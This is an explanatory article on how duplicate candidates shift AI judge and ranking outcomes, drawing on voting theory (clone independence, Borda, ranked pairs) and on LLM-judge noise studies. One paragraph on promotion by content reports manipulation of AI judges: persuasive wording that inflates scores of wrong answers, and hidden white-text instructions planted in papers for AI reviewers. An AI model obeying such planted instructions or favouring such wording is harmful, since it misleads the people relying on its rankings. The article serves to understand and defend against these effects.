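# Duplicate candidates in model-based selection: how repetition shifts the choice and how ranking systems guard against it

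## What is a model-based selection step, and what counts as a duplicate?

A model-based selection step is the part of an AI system where a model, or a panel of judges, chooses from or ranks a set of candidates. The candidates can be answers to a question, research ideas, documents, products or AI models. Developers use these steps because language models write far more than people have time to read, and because it is often easier to generate many attempts and keep the best than to get a good one on the first try.

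In model-based selection, as in elections and contests, whoever supplies the candidates can sometimes gain by entering the same one several times. But under some rules the extra entries have no effect, and under others they take votes from each other and the candidate loses. The outcome depends on how the judge works and how the system turns its judgments into a choice.

### The pipeline

Suppose a research group has money for one project. A language model writes eight research ideas, and a second model picks the one to fund. The first model is the generator, the eight ideas are the candidate pool, and the second model is the judge. An aggregation rule, which can be as simple as "highest score first" or "most comparisons won first", converts the judge's verdicts into a ranking. The group funds the top-ranked idea.

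In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a much larger pipeline of this kind. They had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven research topics. A filter removed every idea that closely resembled another, which left about 200 per topic. The same model then compared the surviving proposals in pairs over five rounds of a Swiss tournament, in which each proposal faces another with a similar score and the winner gains a point. The top-ranked proposals went to human experts for blind review.

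Some systems generate and select candidates in a loop. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which one component generates scientific hypotheses, another reviews them, a third ranks them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, and a fourth writes improved versions of the leaders. The improved versions join the pool and compete with the originals. Such a pool will tend to fill with variants of the leading hypotheses, and Co-Scientist has a separate component that measures how similar the hypotheses are, groups them and helps to remove duplicates.

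In both of those pipelines one system supplies all the candidates, but elsewhere they come from rivals. "Producer" here means whoever gains when a given candidate wins, which may be a generator, a company, a seller or an author. The best-known case with many producers is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the one they prefer. The candidates are whole models, the judges are the site's users, and a statistical model turns the votes into a public ranking. Hays, Li and colleagues note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that consumers, investors and the technology companies themselves treat arena rankings as a credible signal of quality, so a company has good reason to care about its rank.

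### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes three ways a judge can read the candidates.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each candidate alone, say from 1 to 10, and the aggregation rule sorts the scores. This takes little compute, since eight ideas need only eight readings, but a judge that sees one idea at a time cannot notice that two of the eight are the same. *RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking reviews, makes this point about redundancy among the top results of pointwise rankings.

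In pairwise judging, the judge compares two candidates at a time and names the better one. Eight ideas make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders. Careful designers use both orders because language models tend to favour an answer for its position on the page. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) does this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which compare research ideas on five criteria such as novelty and feasibility. Si and colleagues chose pairs because the models they tried were poor at predicting a paper's review score directly. Shown one accepted and one rejected conference submission, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the study's own research ideas, it agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 56.1% for the reviewers among themselves. These figures are from a 2024 model, but they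 give an idea of how noisy a judge can be on a subjective task.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) states that sorting N texts by pairwise judging takes on the order of N² comparisons, against N judgments for pointwise scoring. Comparing every pair among 200 ideas takes 19,900 comparisons, whereas five Swiss rounds need about 500. In the Swiss rounds, however, each idea is compared with only five others, and the result can depend heavily on which five.

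In listwise judging, the judge reads the whole list at once and returns a ranking or a winner. This is the only one of the three methods in which the judge sees all members of a set of duplicates together.

One can derive pairwise preferences from scores and a ranking from pairwise preferences, but Li and colleagues warn that these conversions are unreliable with model judges. A judge may score idea A 5 and idea B 4, then prefer B when it compares the two directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A result about copies under one of these formats therefore may not hold under another.

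### From comparisons to strengths

Once a system has a stack of pairwise verdicts, it needs a rule for combining them. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions voting and tournament schemes. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a single number, its strength, and derives from the strengths the chance that one candidate beats another. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

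P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The win probability depends only on the gap between the two strengths. With a gap of 0.4, the stronger candidate wins about 60% of comparisons (1 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.599). A candidate and its own copy have a gap of zero, so the model predicts that each wins half. Hays and colleagues report that Arena's top model, at the time they wrote, beat the model in 20th place 58% of the time. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.32, which is fairly small for models so far apart on the leaderboard.

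Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals a − b, so gaps add up along a chain. If A is 0.4 stronger than B and B is 0.4 stronger than C, then A is 0.8 stronger than C and should win 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Elo ratings, which Co-Scientist uses for its tournament, follow the same curve on a different scale, where a gap of 0.4 is about 70 points.

Nobody observes the strengths directly. They are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With few votes, two equally strong candidates will generally get somewhat different estimates.

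### Copies, near-copies and families

A copy, also called a clone or replica in the literature, is an identical second entry of a candidate. A near-copy differs in wording or detail but is the same candidate in substance. A family is a candidate together with all its copies and near-copies.

In the funding example, suppose idea 2 proposes that a chatbot should state how sure it is before it answers a question. Idea 7 is a copy because it repeats idea 2 word for word. Idea 5 is a near-copy because it proposes that a chatbot should "preface each reply with a confidence estimate", which would lead to the same experiments. The other five ideas are unrelated to these three and to one another. The pool then has eight entries but six families, one of which contains ideas 2, 5 and 7.

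Exact copies are easy to define and, in text, easy to find, but near-copies are harder to define and find. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines approximate clones as candidates that lie close together on some measure of distance and that every judge values about equally. Their example is an answer in which a synonym replaces one adjective. They also note that one must first decide what counts as a candidate. In data for training chatbots, it could be a single answer, a question together with its answer, or the model that wrote the answer, and a duplicate under one reading may not be a duplicate under another. For whole models, Hays and colleagues give the example of a company that submits several similar checkpoints (saved states from the same training run).

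Software cannot directly measure whether two texts have the same substance, so it usually compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Si and colleagues counted two ideas as duplicates when the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, exceeded 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. They used another embedding model, so the figure does not transfer directly to Si and colleagues' research ideas, but a score above a threshold is still only an estimate of near-copying.

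Near-copies also behave differently from exact copies when a judge compares them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether a single strength score per model predicts how often related models beat each other. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of one model, votes were as lopsided as if the strength gap were 1.37 times its fitted size, so a gap of 0.4 would yield 63% wins instead of 60%. The multiplier falls to about 1.2 if ties are counted rather than dropped. This is probably because siblings share most of their traits, so the voter's choice depends on the few details that differ. Versions of one model also tied more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. The effect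 hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but it means the Bradley–Terry formula is least accurate for near-copies.

Families matter because a producer benefits when any member wins. If idea 2, 5 or 7 wins, the same project gets the money. In Hays and colleagues' model of arenas, a company gains when one of its models tops a leaderboard, whether the overall one or a narrower one, such as the leaderboard for models anyone can download. The average standing of its models doesn't matter, so a near-copy that finishes last does not hurt the company as long as another of its models finishes first. The relevant quantity is therefore the chance that some member of the family wins, not the chance that any single entry does. Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones when adding copies does not change which family wins.

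Members of a family may belong to different producers. Two companies, or two generators, may arrive at the same idea separately, in which case they compete with each other. The incentive to add copies arises when one producer owns several members.

### Promotion by number, by content and by authorship

Entering copies of a candidate is a form of promotion that relies on the number of entries. Each entry can be honest, with no false claims or deceptive wording, so a judge that reads it alone has nothing to object to. Any advantage comes from the composition of the pool.

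Promotion by content works inside a single entry, through wording that praises the entry or addresses the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that adding persuasive language to solutions of mathematical problems often raised the scores of wrong solutions, and that all 14 judge models tested were susceptible. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording a paper's abstract, without an open appeal, was enough to raise AI reviewers' ratings. A cruder method is to hide an instruction to the reviewing model in white type on a white page. Smithsonian Magazine cited a count by the journal Nature of 18 preprints with such hidden messages, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported that prompts for AI reviewers had appeared in published papers.

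A judge model may favour text that it or a similar model wrote, even when that text has no extra entries or special wording. This tendency is known as self-preference. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes most of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty.

A producer can combine all three. In the funding example, the generator could enter one idea three times, call it a breakthrough each time, and be judged by a model from its own line. But the remedies differ. Deleting duplicates doesn't remove the boast from the entry that remains, and hiding the authors' names from the judge leaves all three entries in place.

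### Duplicates that nobody intended

Many duplicates arise without any strategy, because a generator that receives the same request repeatedly tends to repeat itself. Si and colleagues gave their model the titles of all its earlier ideas and told it to avoid repetition, but only about 5% of the 4,000 ideas per topic survived the duplicate filter. The share of new ideas fell as generation went on, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off. A pool of eight should therefore contain a smaller share of duplicates than a pool of thousands. The filter's threshold of 0.8 may also remove some ideas that really differ, so the true number of distinct ideas could be higher than 200. Some designers of idea generators now routinely measure duplication. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), for example, reports the percentage of ideas that survive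 duplicate removal for each version of its system.

Researchers disagree about how much models repeat themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that single models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models also give strikingly similar responses. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, it reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models, taking 50 answers from each, and found one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones instead of two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, so eight answers drawn at random would include six or seven rivers on average. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so other requests should produce fewer repeats.

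Candidates can also repeat each other without being duplicates. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that the models rely on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhymes. Two poems that share a rhyme are not near-copies, but a judge that favors the rhyme will tend to reward both.

A ranking system usually has access only to the entries, and three versions of one idea look much the same whether a producer submitted them to sway the result or a generator repeated itself. Procaccia and colleagues therefore want methods that withstand both accidental duplication and deliberate manipulation.

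## When does adding a copy change the winner?

Suppose for now that judges make no errors, so a judge gives a copy the same score as the original and reaches the same verdict each time it sees a given pair. Real judges are noisier, which gives producers a separate reason to enter copies. Without noise, the effect of a copy can be calculated, and it depends almost entirely on the selection rule.

### Scores, shortlists, lotteries and majorities

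The simplest rule picks the entry with the highest score. Under this rule, adding copies doesn't change the winner, because each copy gets the same score as the original. If one idea scores 7 and another scores 9, ten copies of the first idea still score 7 each, and the second idea wins.

Ties are an exception, and a judge that scores from 1 to 10 will produce many of them. If ideas 2 and 4 both score 9 and the system picks one of the top entries at random, each idea wins half the time. Adding two copies of idea 2 to the draw raises its chance of winning to three in four. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, noticed the same problem in approval voting, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. His remedy is to pick a voter at random and drop the tied candidates that this voter did not approve, then repeat with another voter, and so on.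 Copies stay in or drop out together, so the number of copies doesn't affect which idea wins. The procedure needs a panel, because a single judge that gave both ideas a 9 cannot separate them.

The highest-score rule is also safe only if the scores are absolute. Some systems rescale each judge's scores so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1. Adding a deliberately spoiled version of idea 2 that scores worst then brings idea 2 closer to the leader.

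Adding copies can change the result when the system fills several places. Suppose it shortlists three ideas from a pool with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6. Two added copies of the top idea take second and third place, pushing out the ideas that scored 8 and 7. Copies of the idea that scored 6 have no effect, because they all fall below the cut. Copies therefore help an idea that would have made the shortlist anyway, by removing its competition from the next stage.

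Copies can also push rivals off a judge's ballot. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2011) gives the example of a website that asks consumers to name their two favourite cameras. Sixty percent rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, and the rest have the reverse order. With one model per brand, everybody names Nikon and it wins. If Sony enters two similar models, its supporters name both, Nikon falls to 40%, and a Sony model wins with 60%.

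Some systems draw the winner by lottery and give better candidates a higher chance, for instance to keep some variety in a loop that improves ideas. If an entry's chance is proportional to its weight, then k entries of weight w, against other entries whose weights total W, win with probability

kw / (kw + W).

One of eight equally weighted ideas has a 1/8 (12.5%) chance of being drawn. With one copy its chance rises to 2/9 (22%), with two copies to 3/10, and with six copies to one half. The weight is often an exponential of the score, e^(s/T), where the temperature T controls how random the draw is. Since k·e^(s/T) = e^((s + T ln k)/T), entering a candidate k times has the same effect as raising its score by T ln k, whether the candidate is good or bad. At T = 1, entering it three times adds 1.1 points, roughly the difference between a 7 and an 8.

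Majority voting is a common way to choose an answer: the system samples a model several times on the same question and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose five samples give X three times and Y twice. If somebody inserts two copies of Y, Y wins four to three. In general, an answer that trails by d votes needs d + 1 added copies to win outright.

Under this rule, each entry is both a candidate and a vote, so adding a copy amounts to voting twice. Elkind and colleagues distinguish cloning voters from cloning candidates, and call rules that resist voter cloning false-name-proof. Deleting the repeats would not help, because X and Y would then tie at one entry each. Whether a repeat should count depends on whether it came from a separate attempt.

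A count of answers can also go wrong by treating equivalent answers as different. Suppose two of seven samples answer 1/2, two answer 0.5, and three answer 1/3. A program that counts identical strings will return 1/3, even though four samples gave one half.

### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have studied this last problem for decades. Tideman introduces it with a school election. At 12, he was nominated for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He made a quick calculation and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

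His paper defines a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not the whole field, such that no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes the outcome in either of two ways:

1. A member of the set wins after the removal exactly when some member won before it.
2. An outsider wins after the removal exactly when the same outsider won before it.

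The definition depends only on the rankings, not on what the candidates are like. Exact copies meet it if the judges are consistent, but so do two unrelated candidates that every judge ranks next to each other. With a single judge, any two neighbours in the ranking are clones in this sense.

A rule can fail the test because copies hurt their own group's chances of winning (vote splitting), improve those chances (teaming), or change which of the other candidates wins (crowding).

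#### Vote splitting

Under plurality, each judge names one favourite and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose four of seven judges favour B and three favour A, so B wins. If B's producer enters a copy and B's supporters divide evenly between the two, A wins with three votes to two for B and two for the copy, although four of the seven judges still prefer either version of B to A.

The effect depends on how the supporters choose between identical entries. If each of the four tosses a coin, A wins outright in 6 of the 16 possible outcomes and ties in another 8. But if all four read the pool in the same order and take the first of two identical entries, B keeps its four votes and the copy doesn't change the winner.

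Under plurality, then, a producer has no reason to copy its own candidate, but it may want to copy a rival's, as Tideman did. Elkind and colleagues prove that copying rivals can make any losing candidate with at least one first-place vote win or tie, provided the rivals' supporters divide favourably. If a rival has a votes and the candidate has c, the rival must appear a/c times, rounded up. In the example that is 4/3, so two entries of B are enough. Copying never guarantees success, because the supporters may all choose the same copy.

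The same vote splitting can help a candidate when there is a runoff. In another of their examples, 17 judges choose among four candidates. Eight judges rank C first and the other nine rank it last, with three of those nine putting each of the other candidates first. The top two go to a runoff, where C loses by nine votes to eight. If C enters twice and its supporters divide evenly, both copies get four votes and reach the runoff, so C wins even though a majority of the judges prefer every other candidate to it. Pipelines that shortlist by one count and then hold a final comparison have the same structure.

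#### Teaming

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate below it on each judge's ranking. Suppose three of five judges rank A above B and two rank B above A, so A gets 3 points and B gets 2. Then B's producer adds a second version of B that every judge ranks just below the original.

| Judges | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
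| 3 | A, B, copy | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, copy, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although no judge has changed their opinion of A and B. The copy gives an extra point to B on all five ballots but to A on only three. Each additional copy of B closes the gap by the number of judges who prefer B to A, so enough copies will make B win unless every judge prefers A. With 100 judges, 90 of whom prefer A, A starts 80 points ahead and each copy closes the gap by 10, so eight copies produce a tie and nine make B the winner.

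The reversal requires every judge to rank the copy below the original, and judges have no reason to do that with an exact copy. If they may declare B and its copy tied, and a tie is worth half a point to each, A gets 6 points while B and the copy get 4.5 each, so A wins, as it did before the copy was added. Tideman uses the economist Duncan Black's convention, which also subtracts a point for every candidate ranked above. It gives A 2 points and each version of B −1, so the order is the same. The trick therefore works best with a near-copy that is slightly but visibly worse, which a producer can easily make.

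Copies can change the Borda winner even when judges are allowed to tie them. Suppose three judges rank B, A, C and two rank A, C, B. A wins with 7 points to B's 6, even though B beats A head to head. If B enters four times and the judges tie all four entries, each entry gets 13.5 points and A gets 13. Tied copies can thus help a candidate that beats the leader head to head but does worse against the rest of the pool. Elkind and colleagues find the same pattern when the order of the copies is random. They show that copying only one candidate cannot guarantee it a win against a higher-scoring rival that beats or ties it head to head.

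In that situation, a producer may do better to copy the idea ranked just below its favorite than to copy the favorite itself. In one of their elections, three judges rank A, C, B, D and one ranks D, C, B, A, so A leads C by 9 points to 8. Every judge places B directly below C. Replacing B with three versions of itself gives C 16 points and A 15, however the judges order the three versions.

#### Crowding

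Crowding happens when copies of a losing candidate move the win from a second candidate to a third. It can happen under the Copeland rule, which scores each candidate by its head-to-head wins minus its losses, much like ranking candidates by the number of comparisons they win. For example, suppose one judge ranks A > B > C, another ranks B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. C beats A by three to one, A beats B by three to one, and B and C tie, so C wins with a score of 1, ahead of A with 0 and B with −1. Adding two copies of B changes the winner to A. A beats all three versions of B and loses only to C, so its score rises to 2, while C ties with all three versions and stays at 1.

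The producer of A gains here by duplicating a weak opponent. Ranking by average win rate has the same flaw. If a tie counts as half a win, C's rate falls from 75% to 62.5% and A's rises from 50% to 75%. Ratings fitted to comparisons need separate treatment because they account for each opponent's strength.

### Rules under which copies have no effect

In instant-runoff voting, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, each judge ranks all the candidates. The method eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those votes to the next candidate on each ranking, and repeats until one remains. In the plurality example, A has three votes and the two versions of B have two each. Whichever version is eliminated first, its two votes pass to the other, which then beats A four to three.

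Tideman proves that this always works. When a clone is eliminated, its votes go to other members of its family as long as any are left. Once only one member remains, it holds exactly the votes it would have held if it had entered alone. Ties need extra care, so he again suggests drawing a random voter and choosing the tied candidate whom that voter ranks highest.

He still considers the rule seriously flawed. It can eliminate a candidate that beats every other head to head, and a candidate can lose because a voter moved it up in their ranking. His alternative, the ranked pairs rule, sorts the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. The candidate at the top of the resulting ranking wins.

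Suppose nine judges prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. Ranked pairs accepts A over B, then B over C, and skips C over A because it would complete a cycle, so A wins. If C's producer enters two more copies, A loses narrowly to three candidates instead of one, but ranked pairs considers these losses last and skips them for the same reason, so A still wins. With the copies, the Copeland rule would give A one win and three losses and elect B.

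Under ranked pairs, adding a copy does not change which family of copies wins, because the method uses the size of each margin and does not count how many opponents a candidate has beaten. A copy has the same margin against every outsider as the original, so it adds no information about the contest between families. The comparison between the copy and the original can affect only the order within the family.

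Tideman's original version of this argument proved independence only when no head-to-head contest is a tie and all margins differ, apart from those between clones and outsiders. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) extended the proof to the remaining cases by using a particular tie-breaking rule. This matters for small panels. Five judges with strict preferences can produce only margins of 1, 3 and 5, but eight ideas make 28 pairs, so some margins must be equal.

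The Schulze rule, which is also independent of clones, compares chains of victories. A chain from A to C might run through B, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. A candidate wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. A copy has the same margins against other candidates as the original does, so adding it cannot create a stronger chain between two other candidates.

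Few well-known rules pass the test. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, comes close. Tideman reports that it withstands pairs of clones but not sets of three or more. Three clones can beat one another in a cycle by large margins, which gives each a bad defeat and lets another candidate win.

All these guarantees assume perfect clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) examines what happens when some judges rank another candidate between two near-copies. It measures how far the two are from being perfect clones by the share of judges one would have to remove to make them so, or by the average number of places by which each judge's ranking would have to change. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze can all violate the guarantee, however close the two are to perfect clones. With three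 candidates, a weaker form of the guarantee still holds if they are close enough.

In the same work, Delemazure also tested how often these worst cases matter, using rankings from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and participants in deliberation experiments. The closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner, especially under the three rules that are independent of perfect clones. These rules therefore seem likely to give considerable, but not complete, protection against near-copies.

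### How hard is it to compute a winning strategy?

A producer who wants to exploit a vulnerable rule must decide which candidates to copy and how often. Elkind and colleagues treat this as a campaign management problem in which the manipulator knows every judge's ranking, can copy any candidate, and pays for each copy from a budget. Judges rank a candidate's copies next to one another, but the manipulator does not control their order, so a strategy may succeed under only some orders or under all of them.

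One motivating case is a group of software agents voting on a joint plan, where any agent can easily propose minor variations of the plan it prefers.

The table gives their results for several rules. The middle column assumes that copies are free. The last column concerns the cheapest strategy that works for at least one ordering of the copies.

| Rule | Which losing candidates can copies lift to first place, alone or tied? | How hard is it to find the cheapest strategy? |
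|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Any with at least one first-place vote, but never with certainty | Easy |
| Veto (fewest last places wins) | All of them, with certainty | Easy |
| Maximin (most votes in one's worst head-to-head contest) | Any that no rival beats unanimously, but never with certainty | Easy |
| Borda | Any that no rival beats unanimously; certainty only in some elections | Easy if all copies cost the same, NP-hard if costs vary |
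| k-approval (each judge names k favourites), k of 2 or more | No simple test | NP-hard even to tell whether a strategy exists |
| Copeland, odd number of judges | Any that is not "covered" by a rival, with certainty | NP-hard even if all copies cost the same |

One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and every candidate the other one beats. NP-hard means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

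Veto is the most vulnerable rule in the table. Suppose five judges each strike out the worst idea, and all five agree on which it is. If its producer enters six copies, at least one copy receives no strikes and ties for first place. A system that asks its judges only to name the weakest candidate can be exploited this way.

Maximin is in theory about as vulnerable to copying as plurality, but the judges' rankings of the copies have to form an unusual cyclic pattern. Elkind and colleagues simulated random rankings to see how often copying could reduce every copy's score to a single vote. This happened once in a million trials with five judges and 20 copies, and never with seven judges. A result about what is possible under some set of rankings can therefore overstate the practical risk.

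NP-hardness offers little reassurance for small pools. It describes the worst cases as elections grow, and with eight ideas and a handful of judges, a computer can try every plausible set of copies. A producer may not need the optimal strategy either. Under the Borda count, adding slightly worse versions of one's own candidate will often help without any calculation. A bigger obstacle is probably that the producer doesn't know the judges' rankings in advance, though repeated access to the same judge model would make them easier to predict.

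### Which member of the family wins?

Independence of clones settles which family wins but not which of its members does. Composition consistency, a stricter condition that Laffond, Laine and Laslier introduced in 1996, also requires the winning member to be the one that the same rule would choose if only that family had entered. Elkind and colleagues illustrate it with a society that must pick one of several projects, each with several variants. Under a composition-consistent rule, the society gets the same result whether it chooses the best project first and then its best variant, or chooses among all the variants at once.

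Instant-runoff voting does not satisfy this condition, as a small example shows. Nine judges rank A, B and a near-copy of B called B2:

| Judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, B2 |
| 3 | B2, B, A |
| 2 | B, B2, A |

B has the fewest first places and is eliminated. Its two votes pass to B2, which beats A by five to four. The right family wins, since B would also have beaten A by five to four without B2. But six of the nine judges prefer B to B2. Instant-runoff voting doesn't count the preference of A's four supporters between B and B2, because their votes stay with A throughout. Ranked pairs elects B because B beats both A and B2 head to head.

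Which version wins matters to someone who wants the better version of the idea and to a producer whose rival submitted B2, though it may not matter to a producer that owns both. Under instant-runoff voting, the rival has taken the win from B by entering a version that most judges consider inferior. Under a composition-consistent rule, a near-copy can displace the winning entry only if the near-copy would also win a contest within the family.

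According to Elkind and colleagues, the Copeland rule and all rules that award points by position, including plurality and Borda, lack this property. If the families are known, a system can obtain it by first choosing among the families, with one entry each, and then among the members of the winning family. A system may also be able to find perfect clones from the judges' rankings alone, by looking for groups that every judge ranks together, with no other candidate in between. Elkind and colleagues call this decloning, and note that other researchers already use it to speed up voting rules whose winners are hard to compute.

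## Why does a noisy judge reward extra copies?

Real judges make errors, and a judge that scores each copy separately can make a different error each time. Under the highest-score rule, the system ranks the candidate by the highest score any copy gets, so a producer that enters more copies can expect a higher top score even though the candidate is no better. Copies are harmless under this rule as long as each one gets the same score as the original.

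### The best of several draws

Suppose a judge's score equals an idea's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Idea 2 has a true quality of 6, the only other idea has a true quality of 7, and the system funds the idea with the higher score.

If each idea enters once, idea 2 wins only when its error exceeds the other idea's by more than 1 point. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2, so idea 2 wins with probability 1 − Φ(1/√2) ≈ 24%, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

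Now suppose idea 2 enters k times. It loses only if all k entries score below the rival. When the rival's error is x, a single entry scores below it with probability Φ(x + 1), and all k entries do so with probability Φ(x + 1)^k. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

P(idea 2 wins) = 1 − ∫ Φ(x + 1)^k φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The chance is 37% with two entries, 45% with three, 51% with four and 64% with eight. With four entries, the worse idea is already a slight favourite. The largest of four independent errors averages 1.03 points, so idea 2's best score averages 7.03, against 7 for the rival.

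Extra entries help good and bad candidates alike:

| True quality compared with the rival | Chance of winning with one entry | Chance with four entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 76% | 95% |
| Equal | 50% | 80% |
| 1 point worse | 24% | 51% |
| 2 points worse | 8% | 21% |

The gap matters only relative to the size of the judge's error. If the standard deviation of the error were half a point, idea 2 would win 8% of the time with one entry and 21% with four, as in the last row.

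The rival's producer can copy too. If both ideas enter four times, the better idea wins more often than if each had entered once, because the best of four scores varies less than a single score. Idea 2 then wins only about 15% of the time. So the damage in this example comes from unequal copying, though equal copying still gives the judge four times as much to read.

### When do copies get different errors?

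Extra copies raise an idea's chance of selection only if the judge's errors differ between copies. Suppose half the variance of idea 2's error is shared by all its entries, perhaps because the judge scores its topic too low. Its chance with four entries then falls from 51% to 42%. If the whole error is shared, the chance stays at 24% regardless of the number of copies.

A judge that always gives the same text the same score gives exact copies no advantage, except in ties. Whether a model judge does this depends largely on its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored the same answers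 five times. The average standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make a judge consistent. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that, at temperature 0, 89% to 94% of short-question items got the same mark in all five runs. For essays, only about 10% of the marks were the same across six runs served by two different hosting companies. A research proposal is more like an essay than a short question, so exact copies of a proposal may well get different scores.

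A judge can be fairly consistent even at a higher temperature if the task is simple. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, a judge running at temperature 0.7 gave 86% to 90% of the items the same score in all five runs.

Submitting near-copies can help even when the judge has no randomness, because it may score two wordings of the same idea differently. Gal, for example, found that a reworded abstract raised AI reviewers' ratings. Each new wording, rather than each reading, then gives the producer another chance at a high score. Averaging several scores for each entry reduces the random error but doesn't remove the judge's reaction to the wording. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, similarly found that repetition made the scores more precise but left each judge's own bias in place.

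On a site like Arena, even exact copies of a model get separate errors. Each copy faces different opponents, questions and voters, so two copies will almost never finish with the same record.

### How well do judges separate candidates for one task?

Candidates for the same task are often close in quality, so random errors in the judge's scores are more likely to decide which one wins. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the answer with the highest score won. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement arose because some prompts get worse answers than others, which doesn't help with choosing between answers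 to one prompt.

The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. It captured 21% of the improvement a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The pool was difficult because two of the four answers came from the same version of Llama 3.3 70B and a third came from that model with different instructions. But a pool with several members of one model family is difficult in the same way.

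GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a sample of 500 prompts, 99% had a tie for the top score. Exact copies help even under a perfectly consistent judge when answers tie, and this exception may therefore be the normal case for judges that score each answer alone. Landesberg also averaged five scores for each answer, which cut the share of tied top scores to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4% on that sample.

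In a pilot with 24 prompts, one generator wrote all four answers to each prompt, and a weaker judge, GPT-4.1-mini, chose among them. The judge's choices captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but it suggests that a judge's choice among one generator's repeated attempts can be close to random.

Stronger judges captured much more of the possible improvement. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, their shares ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. The judging format also mattered, but pairwise comparison helped in one test and hurt in another, so a designer cannot assume that switching to it will remove the noise. With two answers, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised its share from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a test with four answers and 40 prompts, comparing all six pairs captured 68.6%, while scoring each answer alone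 captured 79.8%.

Adding weak candidates can make a judge's choice worse even if no producer is trying to win. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents and found them less accurate when a verified piece of work competed with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it faced one. Some drop is expected, because the verified work has to outscore every alternative, including any that the judge happens to overrate.

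### The winner's curse

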